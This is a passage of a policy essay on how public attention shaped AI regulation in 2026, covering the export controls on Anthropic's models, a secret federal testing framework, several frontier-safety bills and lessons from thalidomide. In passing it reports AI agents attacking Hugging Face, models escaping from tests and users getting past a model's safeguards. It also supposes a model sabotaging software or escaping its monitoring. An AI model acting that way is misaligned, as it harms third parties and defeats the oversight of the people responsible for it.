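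Attention also helps explain which parts of the Act lasted. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. Anyone can picture the victims of those apps, while few voters knew when the rules on hiring software were due to start. But the delay also had a practical reason, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

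### Export controls on Anthropic's models

A few officials made the clumsiest intervention of 2026 in about a day. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks for months, but their statements and actions changed remarkably after this news. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary arrangement to test new models and explicitly ruled out a licensing system.

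Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, a week later. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions said the administration had asked for feedback. Senior officials spent the next 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

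On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the danger. The company believed the problem was a narrow technique for getting a model to find minor software flaws, and that other public models could find those flaws without it. An official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the government's concerns. The department lifted the controls on June 30 (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.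 The company had agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) in Foreign Policy In Focus.

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, by former government lawyer Egan (2026), calls the controls unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export law fits AI models poorly, partly because the administration had rescinded, a year earlier, the rule that would have put the models' weights on the control list. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government used no formal test or agreed threshold for what was too dangerous to release.

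The order was also poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's American staff could apparently keep using both models, so the order restricted customers far more than internal deployment. Leicht fears this kind of rule, but he expects public anger to produce it. The officials were worried about misuse by outsiders, and taking a model away from outsiders does reduce that risk, but only slightly if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things.

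### A testing framework that nobody can read

The arrangement Trump's order had called for was just as private. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes how companies began to treat the government's requests as orders. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this limit. Officials approved a wider release in July.

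The White House reportedly finished its testing framework around August 1 but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies' trusted partners. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the suit and argued that officials were choosing which companies could sell their products, and to whom, without congressional oversight.

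In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the records but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

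Some secrecy is reasonable, because describing how officials test for cyberattack skills could help someone cheat the test. That reason doesn't cover the legal basis or the list of partners, which are also secret. The framework may be well designed, but independent experts can't check its accuracy or tell whether officials treat a company that has angered the President like any other. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a government that lets one party's campaign staff use a new model before an election and denies it to the other's. A secret list of trusted partners would make such favoritism hard to discover.

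### Whether these were quiet decisions

Officials can intervene clumsily without voters demanding it. They decided what to do about Fable 5 in private calls three days after its release, and AI barely registered in Pew's poll the following month. The people with influence over the decision were a few senior officials and the head of a large company.

The press had covered Mythos since April, though, so there was some attention in the background, and officials may have acted fast because they feared blame for a cyberattack. Leicht could also answer that a day of tense phone calls is nothing like the patient expert negotiation he has in mind. This is a good reply, but it means low public attention is not enough. His plan also needs officials who consult experts, take their time and explain themselves, and public inattention does not make them do so.

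This weakens the simple comparison of quiet and noisy politics that assumed quiet politics produces either a precise rule or nothing. Suppose instead that it produces a precise rule with probability q and a clumsy one with probability k. With a again the benefit of a precise rule and b the harm of a clumsy one, the expected benefit of quiet politics is

q·a − k·b

If a and b are equal, quiet politics reduces the risk only when it produces precise rules more often than clumsy ones. With q = 0.2 and k = 0.3, for example, it would increase the risk on average.

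### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Leicht's example of what attention does to policy is a 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and to protect workers and the environment. Leicht calls it an incoherent version of an already bad idea. He thinks the two politicians would have turned against AI anyway, and that safety campaigners only added some of the arguments.

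The criticism is partly right. Developers could keep training and using models in their existing data centres, so the bill would do little about an unreleased model that is already dangerous. The bill also ties unrelated problems together, so Congress might settle the safety rules but have to keep the halt in place because of electricity prices. It might also resolve the price problem and lift the halt with only weak safety rules.

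But a construction ban is easier to check than most safety rules, because an inspector can see whether a company is obeying it. It would also limit the growth of computing power and give developers a reason to want a safety law quickly. Leicht, a critic of the bill, complains that would-be supporters now defend it only for its ability to "send a message". That can still be useful if a drastic bill makes a careful one look moderate.

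### Sharper and blunter bills in late 2026

In September attention rose quickly in Congress. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists that month's events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that stopping one incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. Schiff, a Democratic senator, cited the week's news and warnings as a reason to legislate in his newsletter *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

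The resulting proposals included blunt ones such as Kennedy's kill switch and Sanders's ban on superintelligence, but senators expected none of the bills to advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own safety bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

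Three more detailed proposals followed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
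- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

The SAFE AI Act addresses catastrophic risk best, because it covers internal deployment. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. That power is very broad, but specialists would set the numerical limits and could revise them.

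The bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) reflects both public concern and careful drafting. Jacobs cites models that escaped from tests and Americans' worries about AI, while Don Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. The bill's main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most other measures would start 18 months later, by which time developers will have replaced their models several times.

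Rising attention therefore coincided with both cruder and more precise proposals. That fits Leicht's description of attention as a bet that makes outcomes more variable, but not his stronger claim that it disconnects policy from its merits. He could still be proved right, because none of these bills was law by early December 2026, and legislators may weaken the detailed ones in negotiation.

### How much the cases can show

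| Decision | Public attention | Who had most influence | Fit with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models, 2023 | Wide use of ChatGPT, few searches about regulation | National governments and the European Parliament | Fairly good, with a threshold that dated quickly |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Few searches | Developers, investors and the governor | Good on paper, but vetoed |
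| Moratorium vote, July 2025 | Few searches | State officials and campaigners on other issues | Kept the way open for state rules |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More searches, mostly prompted by chatbots | Academics, Wiener and developers | Right companies, weak duties |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Under 4% named AI in July | A few officials and Amazon's chief executive | Poor |
| Federal testing framework, August 2026 | Still low in polls | The White House | Unknown |
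| Federal bills, late 2026 | 35% counted AI among their most important issues | Legislators and specialists | The SAFE AI Act is very good on paper |

The decisions made with the least public attention were not the most precise, so low attention does not generally produce good policy. But these cases can't establish that high attention does. Suppose three of six comparable cases had high attention, three had low attention, and three of the six produced good rules. Even if attention made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that all three good rules came from the same group. The real cases are less comparable because they come from different governments, the models grew more dangerous throughout, and legislators also learned what to regulate from the incidents that attracted attention.

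Successive versions of a single bill are better evidence, because the sponsor and the subject stay much the same. The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but harmful overall because it would have overridden so many state laws. The sponsors narrowed the override during seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) shows careful drafting of the provisions on emergency orders, which require the government to justify an order at a hearing and provide for court review. The bill still stopped states from adding some new duties for frontier developers.

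By December, after the autumn's alarm, the revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws. It had also lost its formal Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, although Trahan was still talking to him. Specialists had won the first concession before attention surged in September, so the surge can explain at most the second. On this evidence, attention left the bill's technical parts largely intact but changed which compromises its sponsor was willing to make. It may also have lost her a vote she would need to pass the bill.

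## Attention that arrives only after an accident

Leicht wants the issue kept quiet until at least the next presidential election, but nobody can guarantee that. Attention in Congress jumped within weeks in September 2026, and a single bad accident could raise attention among voters much further. People who keep frontier AI out of politics today may only be postponing public attention until after an accident. Whether postponing it is wise depends on how well governments respond to disasters, and on whether a smaller AI disaster happens before a catastrophe.

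### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that Americans rarely pay close attention to any domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. He thought their interest usually went through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad situation exists and alarms some experts, but the public hardly notices.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten the public, which also becomes confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
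3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from millions who benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. Another issue is usually causing alarm by then.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes that the government created earlier usually survive.

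Downs gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still ran anti-poverty programmes after most voters had lost interest in poverty. Peters and Hogwood (1985) support this part of the theory, finding that governments usually created and reorganised agencies most actively at the peak of public concern or just after it. A short burst of attention can therefore have a lasting effect if it leaves an institution behind. The scare over leaded petrol left none, because Congress never funded the follow-up research.

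Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and are not exciting in themselves. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. It has directly harmed few people so far, many people and companies profit from it, and television crews cannot film an unreleased model. The attention of autumn 2026 could fade for these reasons. Downs also thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. This may not hold for AI. Models keep getting more capable, so the danger could be greatest after people have lost interest.

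### Disasters as openings for policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. His book *After Disaster* examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) builds on John Kingdon's theory that new policy becomes possible when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together. A disaster can get a problem recognised and change the mood overnight, but somebody must already have a solution.

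People who have promoted a policy for years know this opening will be short, so they quickly present the disaster as proof that the country needed their policy. Their opponents try to slow the process until the alarm fades and the policy's costs become clear, and some disasters lead to no policy change at all.

Birkland used to think that disasters made the causes of a problem clearer, but now thinks they often lead people to propose more explanations. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, largely because it had the power and the votes to pass those measures. The response to an AI accident may likewise depend on which tools are available, as it did when officials used export controls on Anthropic's models.

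Birkland offers several of these ideas as hypotheses and admits that researchers tend to choose fields where disasters are common. His account is therefore more useful for explaining what happens after a disaster than for predicting how often disasters lead to good laws.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. In April 1961 he introduced a bill to strengthen regulation and increase competition. According to MDedge, his draft would have let other companies make a patented drug after three years if they paid royalties. It would also have denied patents to modified drugs unless they worked significantly better than the originals.

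Before introducing the bill, Kefauver asked the FDA what it wanted in a new law. Winton Rankin, a senior FDA official at the time, described the meeting in the National Library of Medicine interview *Winton Rankin* (1974). The agency made suggestions out of respect for a senator, but did not expect the bill to pass. The existing law required evidence only of safety. The agency recommended that companies also have to prove that their drugs worked, although some of its own doctors doubted that a government agency could judge this.

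President Kennedy's administration had other priorities. Wilbur Cohen, who managed the administration's health legislation, called the bill's patent provisions "problem number 37" in another interview (National Library of Medicine, *Wilbur J. Cohen*, 1974). A Senate subcommittee removed most of those provisions in 1962. Cohen and his assistant then negotiated further amendments with a lawyer for the drug companies and a Republican committee lawyer. They did not invite Kefauver, who denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor in June. Cohen thought the negotiations were the only way to get enough votes. The health secretary later told a House committee that his department did not support the amendments, and the bill seemed likely to die.

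Meanwhile, thalidomide was causing a disaster abroad. A German company had introduced it as a sedative in the 1950s, and doctors in more than 40 countries prescribed it, including to pregnant women with morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. At the time, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian, describes how Kelsey sent the application back for better evidence while the company pressured her and her superiors. In 1961 she learned that the drug could damage nerves, and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy.

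Babies in several countries were being born with shortened or missing limbs. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* explains how the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced the defects to thalidomide. About a fifth of the mothers in his first survey mentioned the drug, but when he asked about it specifically, half said they had taken it. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, reached the same conclusion independently. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

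American newspapers paid little attention at first. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, warned the FDA, and later Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a few reports, but coverage then faded. Kefauver's staff revived it by telling the *Washington Post* about Kelsey, and the paper put her on its front page on July 15 (Capital & Main gives the headline as "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market"). Americans also learned that the company had given the pills to more than 1,200 doctors for supposed trials and that about 20,000 patients had taken them. The FDA linked 17 births in the United States to the drug.

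Congress then acted quickly. Kennedy sent the Senate seven more amendments on August 1, and the Senate passed the bill that month. The House approved the final text by 347 votes to 0 on October 4, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the *Post*'s story.

### How earlier work shaped the law

Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to national shock rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. Shock explains why Congress acted in 1962, but much of what it passed came from the earlier work. Cohen pointed out that Congress could have passed a bill that simply condemned thalidomide. Instead, according to Rankin, large parts of the health department's draft went into the law without significant change. He thought that without Kefauver's hearings, Congress might have passed a weaker law several years later.

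The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, did not address the thalidomide disaster, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Rankin said this too, but was sure that the scandal got the requirement passed. Other provisions addressed the danger much more directly. The FDA now had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, whereas previously a company could go ahead if the agency did not object. The agency also gained more control over trials of experimental drugs, and patients in them had to give informed consent. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says that the agency drafted provisions specifically to prevent another such disaster.

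Cohen had also looked for a power that would still be useful decades later. After reading the history of the previous drug law, he chose the power to require good manufacturing practice. He reasoned that the next disaster would not involve thalidomide, and the companies had no strong objection to a standard that also bound their competitors. But the drug companies kept most of what they cared about. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, notes that most of Kefauver's provisions for price competition were gone by the time the bill passed.

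The law also had critics. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs would not have worked, so the fall doesn't show how many useful medicines patients lost. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and criticises their reliance on animal testing. It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats or mice, so tests on those animals could have missed the danger. That is a good objection to relying on rodents, but Kelsey had kept the drug off the market by demanding better evidence from patients, and the 1962 law made such evidence a much larger part of drug approval.

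Kelsey's authority came from an earlier disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze, and patients died. Congress had let several drug bills stall, but the deaths led it to pass a law in 1938 that required evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. Although the law came too late for those patients, it later helped spare most American families from thalidomide.

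### The response to September 11

Proposals prepared before a disaster can also be a poor fit for the problems it exposes. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, before any official inquiry had established why they succeeded. Birkland writes that the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. These provisions made it easier to prosecute crimes related to terrorism and to gather intelligence.

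The September 11 hijackers carried small weapons through airport checkpoints, and the cockpit doors did not keep them out. Aviation specialists already knew that security was lax. Congress dealt with airport screening and cockpit doors in separate legislation from the new intelligence powers. It also adopted many older proposals that had little to do with how the hijackers got control of the planes. The government set up its main inquiry more than a year after the attacks. The inquiry's 2004 report criticised the FBI and CIA more than airport security, so new intelligence powers had some relevance. But Congress had granted them before the inquiry began, without knowing which powers the agencies lacked and which they had failed to use.

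Advocates had proposals ready in both 1962 and 2001. But by 1962, senators had spent three years questioning drug companies in public, and officials added provisions aimed at the new disaster. In 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act too quickly for much similar checking. Some of the time saved by having a draft ready should go to comparing it with what happened.

### Preparing AI policy before an accident

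Leicht advises people who expect an AI issue to become prominent to "pre-stage" policies for it, by predicting what politicians will want to say once voters care and developing a good policy that lets politicians say it. His main example is jobs. Economic populists may want to tax AI companies by the token, a unit of text that a model processes. Leicht would try to persuade them in advance that a higher tax on all corporate income would be just as popular and much better policy. This takes little effort before an issue becomes prominent, because few politicians have committed to a position yet.

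Leicht would prefer to settle frontier safety before the public gets involved, but the same advice applies if he fails. By December 2026 advocates had detailed bills to build on, including the SAFE AI Act. A prepared AI bill would go out of date faster than a drug bill, so it should rely on powers that officials can adapt, as Cohen did with manufacturing practice.

The thalidomide case supports preparing rules in advance more than it supports keeping public attention low. Kefauver prepared his bill through public hearings, which Rankin said revealed abuses whose extent the FDA had not known. Rankin also thought that a regulator could not get far ahead of public support. If specialists prepare AI rules entirely in private, they may miss similar evidence, and few legislators will understand the draft when they suddenly need it. Companies can also prepare, and they can usually afford more lawyers.

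### When the warning is missing or hard to read

A plan to act after an accident fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. Leicht himself writes that with AI, "things might go well until they don't" and that warnings may be hard to interpret. The United States learned of thalidomide's dangers from a disaster that happened mostly in other countries, but a loss of control over AI might not stay in one country. A group planning to seize power would also try to give no warning.

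Lenz could identify thalidomide as the cause partly because the birth defects were so rare that a cluster stood out. If the drug had slightly raised the rate of a common illness, doctors might have taken many more years to find the cause. AI could also cause harm that is hard to trace. Investigators might trace an epidemic to a laboratory without learning that a model had helped to design the pathogen, or mistake a model's sabotage for an ordinary software fault. Leicht also expects the opposite error of blaming AI for unemployment that has other causes.

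People can draw opposite conclusions from even an obvious accident. The nuclear industry told Congress that Three Mile Island showed its backup systems worked. An AI developer could say the same when its monitoring detects a model that has escaped, while critics ask why the model could escape at all. The incidents of 2026 increased attention in Congress but did not settle which law it should pass. Birkland suggests that if harmful events become frequent, they may stop drawing much attention. A series of minor AI incidents could therefore make the public less responsive to a more serious one.

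### When it would be better to wait

A simple calculation shows what someone must believe to prefer waiting. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if public attention stays low and no warning event occurs. Early attention multiplies this risk by a. If things stay quiet instead, a warning event comes in time with probability w, and the late response multiplies the risk by b. Without a warning, the risk remains R. The average risk from waiting is therefore

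R × [w·b + (1 − w)] = R × [1 − w(1 − b)]

and early attention is better when

a < 1 − w(1 − b)

This illustration uses invented values:

| Assumption | w | b | Early attention is better if a is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a warning, useful response | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Even chance of a warning, panicked response | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| No warning | 0 | Any value | 1 |
| Very likely warning, excellent response | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

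If there is an even chance of a warning and the response to it would be useful, waiting reduces a 10% risk to 8% on average. Early attention would have to cut the risk by more than a fifth to do better. If the late response is panicked, waiting raises the average risk to 11.5%, so early attention can be better even if it does some harm. If no warning comes, the quality of the late response doesn't matter, and early attention is better if it reduces the risk at all. Waiting looks best when a warning is very likely and the response to it would be excellent, which is also when preparing a good law in advance is most useful.

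Suppose early and late attention have the same effect (a = b). If attention reduces the risk, early attention is better unless a warning is certain, because the late response may never come. If attention increases the risk, waiting is better for the same reason. Someone who agrees with Leicht that public pressure makes safety rules clumsy could therefore prefer quiet when a warning is unlikely. But people are usually more frightened and hurried after a disaster than before one. If early attention multiplies the risk by 1.1 and a panicked late response multiplies it by 1.3, early attention is less harmful when the chance of a warning is 50%.

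The calculation leaves out any benefit from quiet work by experts. If the rules they wrote cut the risk by a quarter without public attention, and the late response reduced the remaining risk by the same proportion as before, the threshold of 0.8 would fall to 0.6. Waiting would be less attractive if the calculation also included the harm from the warning event itself, which for thalidomide meant thousands of injured children, and any chance that the catastrophe comes before the late response takes effect.

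Early attention may also fade before it is needed, as Downs would expect. Suppose it would multiply the risk by 0.7 if it lasted, but has a 50% chance of fading without any effect. Its average multiplier is then 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8. An early law or a well-funded inspectorate would reduce this problem because it could keep working after voters lost interest.

Finally, early attention may change the chance of a warning event. More careful developers might have fewer small accidents, while stricter disclosure rules might reveal more of the accidents that do happen. The calculation also omits the possibility that a warning could follow early attention and prompt a further response. Officials who already had inspectors and legal powers would probably handle that warning better than officials who had neither.
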